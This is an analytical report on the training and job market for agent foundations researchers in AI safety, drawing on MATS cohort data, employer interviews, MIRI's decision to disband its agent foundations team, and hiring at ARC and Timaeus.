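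The number of theorists trained is less certain. The totals suggest that it roughly halved, but the ranges overlap, and the earlier MATS figure may be too high. If each agent foundations mentor in 2023–24 took only one fellow, the earlier total would be 6 to 18, the same as the later one. So the general programs probably trained about as many theorists as before, or fewer, while the number of places in those programs at least doubled.

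In 2026, a place at SPAR or the camp also provided less training than a full-time place. Ten hours a week for three months is about 130 hours, while four months of full-time work is nearly 700. In the later period, between 2 and 11 of the theory places were part-time places like these. Someone can use a part-time place to find out whether the subject suits them, but few people could learn it well enough in that time to do original work.

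SPAR's missing rounds are one of two gaps in the data that could change this conclusion. The autumn 2025 round had about 90 projects, of which perhaps one was on agent foundations if the round resembled the next one. The autumn 2023 and spring 2024 rounds could also have had a few, though the 2023 list gives little reason to expect many.

A more serious omission is the specialist programs: PIBBSS (later renamed Principles of Intelligence), the Dovetail fellowship, Kosoy's mentoring outside MATS, the Center on Long-Term Risk's own program and Iliad's courses. Since the general programs had only 6 to 18 theory places in the later period, one specialist fellowship with a dozen places could double the number. Theory training may therefore have moved out of the general programs instead of shrinking. Settling this would require counting the specialist places in both periods, because any that existed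 in 2023 would raise the earlier total too.

Researchers were still interested in agent foundations. AI Safety Tracker lists a free five-day Iliad conference in Berkeley in August 2026 for more than 100 researchers who take mathematical approaches to alignment. Its topics included agent foundations, singular learning theory and safety by debate. The conference brings together far more people than the general programs had theory places that year, but most of those who attend as researchers already have a subject. Attendees can find a mentor there, but five days is too short for the mentoring itself.

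## What kinds of researchers did employers ask for?

AI safety employers mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly and well. MATS found this in interviews with research leads, managers and funders in early 2024 and late 2025, though many of the later interviewees expected the demand to change soon. MIRI, long the main employer for agent foundations, was already hiring slowly in that field in 2018 and disbanded its team in 2024. Other employers still pay theorists, but most want work on the mathematics of neural networks.

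### What employers told MATS in 2024

In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS held 31 interviews with senior researchers, heads of organizations, funders and others, on condition of anonymity. MATS wanted to learn which kinds of people safety teams lacked, so that it could choose and train fellows accordingly. To compare the answers, it sorted researchers into three types.

Connectors are conceptual thinkers who link theory to current experiments. MATS's examples were Paul Christiano (the founder of ARC), Buck Shlegeris, Evan Hubinger and Alex Turner. Iterators run a series of experiments, using each result to choose the next. Ethan Perez was the main example, and Neel Nanda was another. Amplifiers know enough to do research themselves but contribute most as managers and communicators.

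| Employer or funder | Preference in 2024 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators over Amplifiers | They had a backlog of experiments |
| Organizations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators over machine learning engineers | The founder usually supplied the research agenda |
| Organizations with 10–30 staff | Amplifiers over Iterators | They had more people and projects to manage |
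| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators over Connectors | They preferred established research directions |
| Universities | Mostly Iterators, but more interest in Connectors than at companies or small organizations | They valued links between today's models and older AI research |

One of the study's writers later said that many interviewees had asked for about 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors, which would make Connectors 2 or 3 percent of new hires. Most organizations would have made an exception for an experienced Connector with a record of good ideas, but one interviewee complained that the field already had plenty of "idea guys" whose ideas were not very good.

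Iterators are also easier to recognize, and even an inexperienced one can be useful within months. An employer can compare two applicants' papers and code, or see who finishes a programming test faster. Most interviewees thought several experts would have to talk with a person over a period of weeks to identify a promising Connector. Employers therefore prefer Iterators partly because a beginner's ideas are hard to judge.

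Companies' hiring needs differed. A commenter familiar with Anthropic's interpretability team said the team considered managers its most important hires, and that one of its main papers would have been impossible without research engineers. The study's writer replied that one manager makes room for 5 to 10 more Iterators. A team can need a manager most urgently and still hire more Iterators than managers.

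MATS inferred that funders would prefer Iterators, so this finding is less direct than the others. Funders had told MATS that they had enough talented applicants but wanted more proposals within a few promising directions, such as topics on which Open Philanthropy had invited proposals or the agendas of MATS mentors. A newcomer with an unfamiliar theoretical agenda would have had trouble getting a grant under such a policy. If funders treated a MATS mentor's agenda as established, an agenda that lost its mentor could also have become harder to fund.

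MATS concluded that it should favor Iterators when choosing fellows. It also warned against judging Connectors by what they produce in a few months, and said the program should be more like a residency than a bootcamp for them.

### Connectors are not agent foundations researchers

Low demand for Connectors is poor evidence of low demand for agent foundations researchers, because the two groups overlap only slightly. According to the 2024 study, most Connectors can design and run experiments, but unlike Iterators, they choose those experiments based on a theory. Turner, for example, developed shard theory and then ran experiments on trained networks. Kosoy's work on learning agents and Demski's proofs about trust need no experiments, so neither researcher fits the description well.

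MATS also largely left agent foundations out of the study. It defined the field as technical research on current and future kinds of AI, and in practice it preferred theory with a strong basis in experiments. In a footnote, MATS said that jobs and funding were concentrated on prosaic alignment, which assumes that advanced AI will be built much like today's systems. It therefore saw few opportunities for theorists who do not make that assumption. This is the study's most direct statement about the job market for agent foundations, but it is MATS's own judgment, and the study does not report how many interviewees shared it.

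One reader objected that asking existing organizations how many Connectors they need "feels a bit like asking a company how many ..." The study's findings support this objection. Most small safety organizations form around one Connector's idea and then hire people to pursue it. Twenty such organizations would have needed 20 Connectors to exist, yet they might report no vacancies for another. The study's writer accepted the point and said that MATS had deliberately avoided saying much about who should found new organizations, because the answer depends on the overall strategy for AI safety.

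Another reader argued that each additional person in a subject adds less, so a hundredth interpretability researcher might achieve little. The writer thought that most agendas could absorb more than a hundred Iterators if they had enough managers and money, but also that five Iterators, an Amplifier and a Connector working together would achieve more than 30 Iterators.

Both objections are about what the field needs, which may differ from what employers will pay for. A newcomer who wants a paid job has to choose from the vacancies that exist, and in 2024 few of them were for Connectors and probably even fewer were for people who only proved theorems.

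### By late 2025, employers expected AI to run more of the experiments

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for an update. Employers still strongly preferred Iterators, but most of the technical organizations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more routine experimental work. Organizations also expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years.

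AI had already made experienced engineers more useful relative to beginners. Senior engineers could spot and fix badly designed AI-written code, while junior engineers often accepted it and ended up with programs that someone had to rewrite. Organizations were also short of senior people to supervise newcomers, so they looked for applicants who could work almost alone. They relied above all on recommendations from trusted colleagues who had worked with the applicant. Fellowships provide such recommendations, which is one reason they matter so much for hiring. Fellows in agent foundations streams can get them too, but they have fewer employers to send them to.

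The largest AI companies have two kinds of safety job. Researchers test new ideas, while others build the successful ones into products. The second group has to improve one part of a model's behavior, such as how often it produces harmful answers, without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. Companies usually fill the product jobs with senior engineers they already employ. Much of the work of shaping a commercial model's behavior is therefore closed to people straight out of a fellowship, whether they trained in theory or experiments. They have a better chance at the research jobs, especially if they know how to evaluate language models.

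Some organizations found even a three-month fellowship project too short to show whether someone could work independently. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them test four or five times as many people but would produce less research. Four weeks may be enough to see how someone handles code and experiments but would rarely be enough to prove an original theorem, so short trials would tend to favor experimenters even if nobody intended it.

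The forecast about Connectors is only weakly encouraging for agent foundations. In the update, MATS describes Connectors as people who create entirely new research paradigms, which could include a theorist who never runs an experiment. But when a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, MATS replied that companies increasingly wanted something like a mixture of Connector and Iterator, or Iterators with exceptional judgment about what to study. Either kind of researcher would still spend much of their time on experiments. MATS also calls the update a synthesis of impressions and gives no number for the "majority", and the forecast's two years have not yet passed.

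### MIRI turned to engineers, then to governance

MIRI made agent foundations its main focus in 2013, and its early job postings were unusually specialized. MIRI's *Seeking Research Fellows in Type Theory and Machine Self-Reference* (2016) advertised a full-time post developing theorem provers that could reason about themselves. The first task was to implement a programming language within itself. MIRI wanted to understand systems that prove things about other systems with similar reasoning powers, which is part of the tiling problem. Applicants needed experience with functional programming, a style close to mathematics.

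In 2017, MIRI began a second line of research that needed many more engineers. Nate Soares (2018) explained in *2018 Update* that MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only with "a (relatively atypical) breed of mathematician". Now it wanted people to build software to test its ideas, much of it in the programming language Haskell. The aim was still theoretical. Soares called it deconfusion, which means becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. But MIRI kept the technical details private, so newcomers elsewhere could not learn the new approach by reading about it.

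MIRI (2018) hoped to add 10 research staff in two years and had hired two by November 2018. It was looking for programmers as good as Google's best and did not require a PhD, research experience or a background in machine learning. It was also hiring for agent foundations, "though at a much slower pace". For those jobs, it generally chose people its staff had already met through online forums, visits and events.

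In December 2020, Soares wrote that the engineering program had largely failed, in the sense that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's cofounder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. According to MIRI (2024), the agent foundations team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, and the institute made no effort to expand it. MIRI was the main employer in agent foundations, so the field's largest team was not growing when MATS began to train people in the subject. A fellow who finished a stream with Kosoy or Wentworth in early 2023 would have had little prospect of a job there.

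In 2023, MIRI's leaders decided to concentrate on policy and public communication. They thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and they had found politicians and the public more receptive to the danger than expected. Lisa Thiergart, who worked there, disagreed and thought research was the institute's greater advantage in the medium to long term. She wanted MIRI to hire more empirical researchers and to use its experience in agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks that could support regulation.

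MIRI's agent foundations team left at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in time. The leaders had considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group that MIRI would house but not fund from its general budget, but decided it was best to part. Someone at MIRI commented below the announcement that the leaders had too little hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves, though the commenter personally thought it was good that the work existed.

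Another participant in that discussion had drafted an open letter against the decision. After talking with the team, this person concluded that the researchers would be better off in an organization that believed in their work, and began helping them set one up. The team had not yet agreed on a leader or a common agenda. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski wrote that he had been out of work for more than a month, and had spent much of the first half of 2024 on discussions about the team's future and then on applications for grants and jobs. He asked readers to support his research with monthly donations.

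MIRI's decision is strong evidence that jobs in agent foundations disappeared, but it does not show that MIRI had come to prefer experiments. Soares and Yudkowsky thought people should not attempt technical alignment of any kind at their current level of intelligence. They wanted to enhance human intelligence first, so that smarter people could solve the problem.

MIRI did not shrink much either. It expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025, close to its 2020 peak of $7.7 million (MIRI, 2025). It had about seven communications staff and a governance team, and hoped to recruit writers, spokespeople and researchers with policy experience. It also supported "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research", but advertised no plans to expand it.

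### ARC and Timaeus want mathematicians for neural networks

ARC, the nonprofit that tries to calculate what a network will do without running it, is one of the few organizations that still hire people mainly for their theoretical ability. It had two research staff in early 2022 and now lists five full-time researchers. In January 2024, it stopped hiring for at least several months.

In 2026, Christiano returned to run ARC and said it would probably grow quickly. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) argues that the safety community undervalues the kind of work ARC does. Christiano puts the chance that existing methods of alignment and control will fail before AI broadly surpasses people at 20 to 30 percent. If they fail, he expects researchers to have months or years, rather than decades, to find an alternative, while more immediate threats take up much of their attention. He therefore wants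 some people to work on an alternative now. He has an obvious interest in recruiting for ARC, but he gives it only about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time.

ARC usually takes people on as visiting researchers for about 10 weeks before offering them permanent jobs. Its visiting posts are open all year, which gives theorists a regular way to join that MIRI's agent foundations team did not offer. ARC wants people with a background in mathematics, theoretical computer science or machine learning, whether or not they have worked on alignment.

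Timaeus, which Hoogland runs, is larger. It had about 20 people (Timaeus 2026) and funding from Coefficient Giving (the new name of Open Philanthropy), the UK AI Security Institute and others. In spring 2026 it advertised three jobs for research scientists and one for an engineer. It described separate profiles for theorists and experimentalists, which show how the two kinds of work differ within one organization. The table compares its requirements with those in earlier and current calls from other employers.

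| Employer | Year | Work | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2016 | Develop theorem provers that can reason about themselves | Functional programming |
| MIRI | 2018 | Build software to test ideas about alignment | Excellent programming or mathematics |
| Kosoy | 2022 | Develop a mathematical theory of learning agents | Original theorems, typically a PhD |
| ARC | 2023 | Design training that leads models to report their beliefs honestly | A theoretical background |
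| ARC | 2026 | Explain how neural networks behave | A strong theoretical background; machine learning experience optional |
| Timaeus, theorist | 2026 | Extend singular learning theory and apply it to alignment | A graduate degree, proofs, and the ability to connect them to predictions |
| Timaeus, experimentalist | 2026 | Apply interpretability methods to very large models | Strong machine learning programming |

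Employers' standards for theorists have changed less than the subjects they hire them to study. Kosoy in 2022 and Timaeus in 2026 both wanted people who could prove theorems, and programming was already part of MIRI's theoretical work in 2016. But MIRI and Kosoy wanted theorists to study reasoning systems and agents in general, while Timaeus and ARC want them to explain trained networks. ARC was never purely an agent foundations employer. In 2022 it was looking for alignment methods that would work however machine learning models turned out internally, and it has since narrowed its search to explanations of what networks do.

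Timaeus's experimentalist role is almost exactly what MATS calls an Iterator. The experimentalist needs enough theory to follow the research, but contributes mainly by "iterating fast on experiments" on models with 10 billion parameters or more. So even Timaeus, which is built around a mathematical theory, needs people with the skills that most empirical streams teach.

Timaeus also confirms part of the 2025 forecast about automation. Its staff already use AI to do theoretical calculations, write code and run experiments, and they now find it harder to check the results than to produce them. They compare the work to supervising graduate students and prefer applicants who have done that. In theorists, they value experience with languages such as Lean, which let a computer check proofs. Timaeus is also starting a program for tenured professors and other senior researchers who want to keep their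 current jobs. These preferences may discourage beginners who are good at proofs, because few beginners have supervised anyone.

### Governments pay for theory, usually for a limited time

Universities now have another source of money for theoretical work on alignment. The UK AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, a fund of £27 million that includes £5.6 million from OpenAI. In the first round, the institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and chose 60 projects. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy spent $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The whole fund is about three times that amount, though it covers more than one year of work.

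The fund is open to a wide range of theorists. Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists its priorities from the most theoretical to the most empirical, starting with information theory and cryptography, then computational complexity, economic and game theory, probability, and learning theory. Agent foundations is not on the list, although game theory and learning theory cover some of the same questions. The fund also pays for experiments. ELLIS Institute (2026) received enough for five researchers to study for two years whether models can detect when they are being tested.

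The money may not last. The government expected to open a second round when it announced the first grants in February 2026, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. But UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says the institute is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) supports mathematics through a separate £59 million program. *Safeguarded AI* describes the program's aim as using AI agents to model and verify critical systems, because AI now writes software much faster than people can check it. According to *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, part of the program pays for long-term work on the theory behind such checks. The program offers jobs to people who like proofs, but those proofs mostly concern whether software and machines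 work correctly, not agent foundations.

ARIA also supports Dovetail, one of the few groups that still recruit specifically for agent foundations. Dovetail (2025) planned a group of about four to six people besides its two leaders, and offered 10-week fellowships in graduate-level mathematics with a possible extension to a year. Both undergraduates and experienced researchers could apply. Dovetail (2026) offered another 10 weeks, extendable only if there was money, and its funding limited it to people who lived in the UK and had the right to work there.

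Private grants can be just as temporary. The post Kosoy advertised in 2022 depended on the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund that collapsed that November along with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In 2026, a former manager of MIRI's communications team was waiting to hear about a grant while studying full time with Wentworth, who could spare a few hours a week to explain his theory.

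## Were new researchers steered away from theory, or did they choose to leave it?

Agent foundations lost most of its mentors at MATS while the program was rejecting almost nobody, so rejections probably explain little of the early decline. But MATS and its funders favored research on current kinds of AI, which may have kept theory small afterwards. Lack of interest among newcomers is a weaker explanation, because almost a third of applicants in 2026 ticked Theory on the application form, and many of those mentors wanted ended up on a waiting list.

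### Four causes and what each predicts

The program's choices, its funders' preferences, the supply of mentors and applicants' interests could each have produced the same mentor lists, but each explanation predicts different evidence beyond those lists.

| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The program preferred empirical mentors | Theorists offer to mentor, and the program rejects them more often than others |
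| Funders preferred empirical work | Theory shrinks where a program depends on a few large funders, and recovers when it finds different ones |
| Theorists stopped mentoring | Few theorists offer, even when the program accepts nearly everyone |
| Newcomers lost interest | Theory streams attract few good applicants, or people leave the subject even when they could be paid to stay |

The causes can also reinforce one another. A theorist who can't get a grant has less time to mentor, and applicants rarely ask for a subject that no listed mentor teaches.

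### How MATS chose its mentors

According to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, the program's executives asked six main questions about each person who offered to mentor that winter:

1. How much would a little more of this research reduce the risk of catastrophe?
2. What do trusted experts think of the person and the research agenda?
3. How much could the field learn by exploring the agenda, and could it lead to a new paradigm if the field needed one?
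4. How much experience does the person have in research and mentoring?
5. What would the person do without MATS?
6. How would supporting the person affect the ideas and talent in the wider field?

Agent foundations could rate well or badly on these questions. It has a strong case on the third, since its researchers want a new way to think about agents. The fifth favors theorists outside universities, because MATS thought the program might add little for a mentor who already had a steady supply of students. But someone who expects advanced AI to resemble today's models will probably rate agent foundations low on the first. The second question, about experts, was new. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Gil and colleagues, lists five similar questions for the previous cohort but not that one.

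MATS was trying to limit its own influence with the sixth question. It had about 60 fellows in a field of about 500 technical researchers, or 12 percent, and it warned that too many mentors with one style of research might "unintentionally steer" the field. The warning is evidence that MATS knew steering was possible, but not that steering had happened.

Two other policies could have unintentionally worked against theory. MATS was short of money, so it allocated places to each mentor according to how valuable it thought one more fellow would be. A theorist could therefore be accepted as a mentor but receive fewer fellows than they wanted. MATS also concentrated on improving the next cohort and made few commitments to later ones. This was a sensible way to spend limited money, but it was better suited to a subject where fellows can produce something in ten weeks than to one where training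 new mentors takes years.

### The complaint about quick, legible projects

In 2023, a reader of MATS's summer retrospective objected to how many of the projects were evaluations, demonstrations or mechanistic interpretability. The reader thought MATS might be favoring work that gives quick feedback and is easy to judge over speculative and neglected agendas. When asked, the reader guessed that without this bias such projects would have made up half their actual share or less, especially evaluations.

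Ryan Kidd replied that MATS was "principally a program for prosaic AI alignment at the moment", so most of its research should fit that description. He argued that projects that often "touch reality" tend to do the most to reduce the risk of catastrophe. MATS supported more speculative work mainly for what the field might learn from it and as a hedge in case the main approach failed. He said the summer's projects had included agent foundations, simulator theory and cooperation among AI systems.

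Kidd accepted that MATS favored research with frequent feedback but denied that this was a mistake. The reader treated quick feedback as a convenient but poor measure of value, while Kidd thought it was part of what made the research valuable. Who is right depends on how much researchers can learn about much more capable models from experiments on present ones, which is also the main disagreement between empirical researchers and many theorists. Kidd's reply is still fairly clear evidence that MATS steered newcomers away from theory, at least mildly, because it shows that MATS deliberately gave theory a supporting role.

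Fellows had their own reason to prefer projects that would produce a paper. At the end of summer 2023, 75 percent of them saw their publication record as a career obstacle. Over 60 percent still did the following winter, though fewer said so at the end of that program than at the start. MATS thought the decline came from fellows concentrating on publishable projects instead of repeatedly changing direction. A fellow who spent ten weeks on a definition of trust and then found a counterexample might have learned more than one who wrote a paper, but would have had less to show an employer.

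### Funders influenced MATS, but it mostly agreed with them

In the same exchange, Kidd said that the choice of mentors was "somewhat conditioned on the preferences of our funders." He added that MATS largely agreed with their priorities but was looking for other donors so that it could support more speculative research.

According to the winter retrospective, MATS chose its mentors first, and the number of fellows it could afford then depended partly on how enthusiastic funders were about those mentors. Mentors whom funders liked could therefore bring in more money and create more places for everyone. This could work against theory streams even if nobody forbade them, because a theorist whom funders did not value would use up places without bringing in extra money.

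Funders also influenced which fellows could continue. For the extension after summer 2023, MATS considered each fellow's research plan, the mentor's endorsement and whether the fellow had won an outside grant, which it treated as independent evidence that the research was good. A fellow whose subject grantmakers disliked could therefore be refused a grant and then have a weaker case for the extension. MATS accepted 25 of the 33 fellows who applied.

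The grantmakers were not very restrictive overall. The next winter, the Long-Term Future Fund, which gives grants for work on risks from AI and other catastrophes, gave extension money to 30 of the 42 fellows who applied (71 percent). The total doesn't show whether theorists were rejected more often than other applicants.

If a shortage of money had been the main reason for theory's decline, theory should have recovered once the shortage eased. In spring 2024 Kidd said that lack of funding was not limiting MATS's plans for that summer, yet the Winter 2025 mentor list had no clear agent foundations mentor. This is evidence against a shortage as the main reason, but funders with enough money can still prefer some subjects to others. MATS had more than one kind of funder by 2024. Its donors included Open Philanthropy, the Foresight Institute, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term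 Future Fund and several individuals, though the donor list doesn't show how much each gave.

Funders may have had more effect earlier, by shaping what people wanted to study before they applied. One participant in the discussion of the winter cohort argued that MATS drew on people already inclined to work at the large AI companies, especially because funding had shifted toward research those companies could do. If so, part of what looks like applicants' free choice was a response to earlier grants.

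### Theorists mostly stopped offering

For summer 2023, MATS made an open call for mentors and supported nearly everyone who responded. Kidd said it declined only about two people. In that cohort the number of clear agent foundations mentors fell from four to two, because Kosoy and Soares did not return. It is unlikely that they were the two MATS declined, since it had supported both the previous winter and supported Kosoy again the next winter, while Soares was leading MIRI as it turned toward policy. Some theorists may have stayed away because they expected a program for prosaic alignment to reject them, but the simplest explanation for that summer is that few theorists offered to mentor.

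MATS worked harder to find mentors in governance, which also lacked them. It approached seven governance and strategy researchers for summer 2023, and only one was interested. For the following year's cohorts it approached 25 and asked them to tell others, which produced seven more expressions of interest. By Winter 2025 governance had six mentors. Kidd did not describe a similar search for theorists, but he was discussing governance and had little reason to mention one. The governance search shows that a program can partly control its supply of mentors.

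By Winter 2025, according to MATS, 87 people had offered to mentor and had asked for 223 fellows in total, while the program expected to have 80. MATS now often rejected offers to mentor, so its preferences mattered more than they had in 2023.

| Track | Offered to mentor | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
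| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |

MATS accepted six of the 15 people who applied to mentor in its Agency category, close to the overall acceptance rate of 44 percent. Interpretability applicants were accepted at a lower rate. But the Agency category covered a mixture of work, and at most one of the six accepted mentors worked on agent foundations. If several of the nine rejected applicants were theorists, MATS's selection kept agent foundations small. If none were, theorists were still not offering to mentor.

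The way mentors were selected may have put theorists at a disadvantage. Twelve outside advisors rated the would-be mentors from 1 to 10, and only one advisor worked on agent foundations. Six worked on control or on attacking models to find their weaknesses, and six on interpretability (most worked in more than one field). All but one of the would-be mentors had at least three reviewers, so an agent foundations researcher would almost certainly have had at least two who worked on something else. Reviewers from other fields may be harsher toward a subject if they doubt its value, or they may be less able to tell good theory from bad.

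MATS tried to correct for this when it chose mentors. It generally accepted applicants with an average rating of 7 or more, then chose some of those between 5 and 7 to make the research more diverse. On neglected subjects, it gave special attention to advisors who specialized in them. It added Clifton and Oesterheld, who study cooperation between AI systems, to its advisors for Summer 2025. That summer 115 people offered to mentor and MATS accepted about half. The cohort produced two clear agent foundations posters, both under Richard Ngo, so the correction had at most a small effect on the strict count.

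### Did applicants want to study theory?

Kidd presented the research interests of 1,331 applicants and 54 would-be mentors for MATS's Summer 2024 and Winter 2025 cohorts, and interpretability was the most popular subject among both applicants and mentors. Many newcomers therefore wanted to look inside neural networks before MATS selected anyone. But MATS was reducing interpretability's share at the time and adding work on oversight and control, so it was not simply following demand.

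Critics of the program made a related point about governance. Akash, a commenter who worked in AI policy, argued that a cohort's interests resulted from the program and its selection process. Akash cited ERA, another fellowship, which had reserved two thirds of its places for governance and technical governance. Kidd replied that a lack of available mentors limited how far MATS could change. Akash's argument also applies to theory. People apply to the mentors they see, so a list of empirical mentors will attract people who want to run experiments, and their applications will seem to confirm that the list was right.

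The summer 2026 application form gives a better measure, because applicants ticked broad tracks before they chose streams. The following figures come from *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned MATS analysis. Applicants could tick several tracks, so many people appear in both of the last two columns.

| Stage | All applicants | Ticked Theory | Ticked Empirical |
|---|---|---|---|
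| Applied | 2,203 | 687 | 1,683 |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 600 | 1,592 |
| Chose streams | 804 | 229 | 638 |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 75 | 147 |
| Received an offer | 126 | 36 | 107 |

In the analysis's table, applicants who had ticked Theory did better than those who had ticked Empirical at only one of the four steps, although according to its written summary they got through most stages at higher rates. The exception was the step when streams ranked the people they wanted, where 33 percent of Theory applicants were ranked, compared with 23 percent of Empirical applicants. At the last step, 48 percent of the ranked Theory applicants received an offer, compared with 73 percent of the ranked Empirical applicants.

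The waiting list held the 63 people whom a stream had ranked but not taken. Of these, 39 (62 percent) had ticked Theory. Mentors wanted more Theory applicants than the program had places for, which is evidence that newcomers had not abandoned the subject.

Applicants lost nothing by ticking an extra box, which weakens this evidence of interest in theory. Only 19 of the 126 offers went to people who had not ticked Empirical, so at least 17 of the 36 Theory applicants with offers had ticked both. A mentor in another track may have ranked some of them, so the 36 offers are not a count of theory places. "Theory" also covered more than agent foundations. The figures show considerable interest in some kind of theory in 2026, but they don't show whether applicants were as interested in 2023, when most of the agent foundations mentors left.

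Applicants could also be interested in theory without being ready for it. In summer 2023 one mentor found no applicant good enough and took nobody. Kosoy's stream asked for original theorems, which few beginners could prove. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, from the same unsigned analysis, shows that completed applications rose from 1,184 for summer 2024 to 2,210 for summer 2026. The share of applicants with doctoral-level education appears to have dropped from 28 percent to 8 percent between the last two cohorts, though much of the drop may be missing data, because the education categories for summer 2026 add up to only 75 percent. A real drop could have made it harder to fill streams that need advanced mathematics.

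### The screening formula favored programmers

MATS screened Empirical applicants in 2026 with a score in which mathematics was worth 7 points out of 100. Machine learning engineering was worth 17.5 (half of the 35 for technical execution), software engineering 10.5, soft skills 15 and research skills 50.

The score for research skills also depended on how close an applicant's experience was to the streams they wanted. MATS multiplied that score by 1 for directly relevant experience, 0.85 for an adjacent subject and 0.6 for a distant one. An applicant from a distant field with perfect research skills would lose 20 of the 50 points, almost three times as many as mathematics was worth.

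A hypothetical mathematician with full marks for research, mathematics and soft skills, but from a distant field and with no programming, would get 30 points for research, 7 for mathematics and 15 for soft skills, or 52 out of 100. An excellent programmer with full marks for soft skills, but only half marks for mathematics and for research in a directly relevant subject, would get 25 for research, 28 for the two kinds of engineering, 3.5 for mathematics and 15 for soft skills, or 71.5.

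That may be a reasonable result for people who will spend ten weeks running experiments. The formula did not apply to the Theory track, however, so the result does not show that MATS screened theorists out of theory. Of the people who passed the first screen, 38 percent of those who had ticked Theory reached the stage of choosing streams, compared with 40 percent of those who had ticked Empirical. The formula mainly made it harder for mathematicians to get empirical places, which were far more numerous. It may have scored them too low even for those places, because MATS (2026), the overview of the unsigned analysis, reports that empirical interpretability streams weighted mathematics heavily when ranking applicants.

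MATS had already favored programmers in earlier cohorts. In winter 2023–24 it paid for some applicants to empirical streams to take tests of general programming ability. Forty percent of accepted fellows had perfect scores, compared with 15 percent of applicants. MATS reported that in three cohorts, scores on these tests predicted admission but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of fellows' work. This is partly because few people with low scores were admitted, which makes any benefit of a high score hard to detect. But if the tests measured something that mattered little to the work, MATS rejected some applicants for a poor reason.

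Mentors made similar judgments in interviews. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant for summer 2024 recalls that mentors were most interested in two résumé projects, a benchmark for making models forget dangerous knowledge and work on tests of autonomous AI. They asked little about more conceptual work, such as a survey paper on AI deception. The applicant concluded that machine learning research close to the mentor's own interests mattered much more than other experience. This is one person's account, and it seems to concern mentors who did not run theory streams. Still, a newcomer who heard such advice would have had good reason to do an experiment next.

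Fellows had some freedom once they joined MATS. In a survey of the summer 2023 cohort, about a quarter had total control over the direction of their research, another quarter worked on a project that the mentor had listed or assigned, and the rest were in between. A few changed streams. MATS has acknowledged the worry that fellows might defer to their mentors without questioning important assumptions, and it encourages them to take ownership of their projects. But fellows mostly chose between theory and experiments earlier, when they chose a stream.

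### Where the early theory fellows went

If newcomers changed their minds about theory, the careers of people who started in it should show this. A 2025 survey of MATS alumni received 123 responses, but MATS does not report theorists' answers separately, and people with successful careers were probably more likely to respond. Individual careers are more informative, but there are few to examine.

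The list below includes people whom MATS, Kidd or Kosoy linked either to the early streams of Wentworth, Soares, Kosoy or Hebbar, or to Hebbar's work on "empirical agent foundations" at MIRI. Hebbar was a mentor, and some of the MIRI group may not have trained in any of the four streams.

| Person | Early work in theory | What came next |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas Larsen | Fellow with Wentworth, then with Soares | MIRI, then AI policy, then the AI Futures Project |
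| A fellow of Kosoy's | Winter 2022–23 stream | A job on Kosoy's agenda |
| Ali Cataltepe | Fellow with Kosoy, winter 2023–24 | — |
| Vivek Hebbar | Mentor, and research at MIRI | Experiments on language models |
| Peter Barnett | Research at MIRI | Technical governance at MIRI |
| Thomas Kwa | Research at MIRI | Proofs about trained models |
| Jeremy Gillen | Research at MIRI | — |
| James Lucassen | Research at MIRI | — |

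The next step is known for five of the eight. Only Kosoy's fellow clearly stayed in agent foundations, though Kwa also continued to do theory in the broad sense. Of the other three, two moved to policy or governance and one to experiments. The sample is far too small to estimate a rate, and it overrepresents people whom MATS or Kidd had a reason to mention.

Thomas Larsen, who wrote most of the 2022 survey of alignment research with Eli, is the best documented case. In MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, he says that without the program he would have been teaching himself Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, because he liked mathematics and had no view of his own about which parts of alignment mattered. The fellowship gave him one. He continued his research at MIRI, then left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organization. He now works at the AI Futures Project, which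 forecasts how AI will develop.

Larsen's move looks more like a change of belief than a search for a salary, since he left a job at the main employer in agent foundations to start an organization. His beliefs changed while he was working under two theorists, so empirical mentors were not necessarily the cause. MIRI's leaders, including Soares, made much the same move toward policy in 2023. At least one grantmaker also understood theory, because by summer 2023 Larsen was himself a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund and ran a workshop for MATS fellows on how the fund made decisions.

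The other researchers' jobs at MIRI changed. By 2023, MATS alumni had founded a team there. In spring 2024, Kidd wrote that he would have been excited for the research of Hebbar, Gillen, Barnett, Lucassen and Kwa to continue at MIRI, which implies that it had ended. Although MATS, which Kidd led, mainly supported prosaic alignment, his regret is some evidence that the program did not want this work to stop. Barnett stayed at MIRI and helped explore its new focus on technical governance, which suggests that the institute's decision mattered at least as much to his change of subject as his own preference did.

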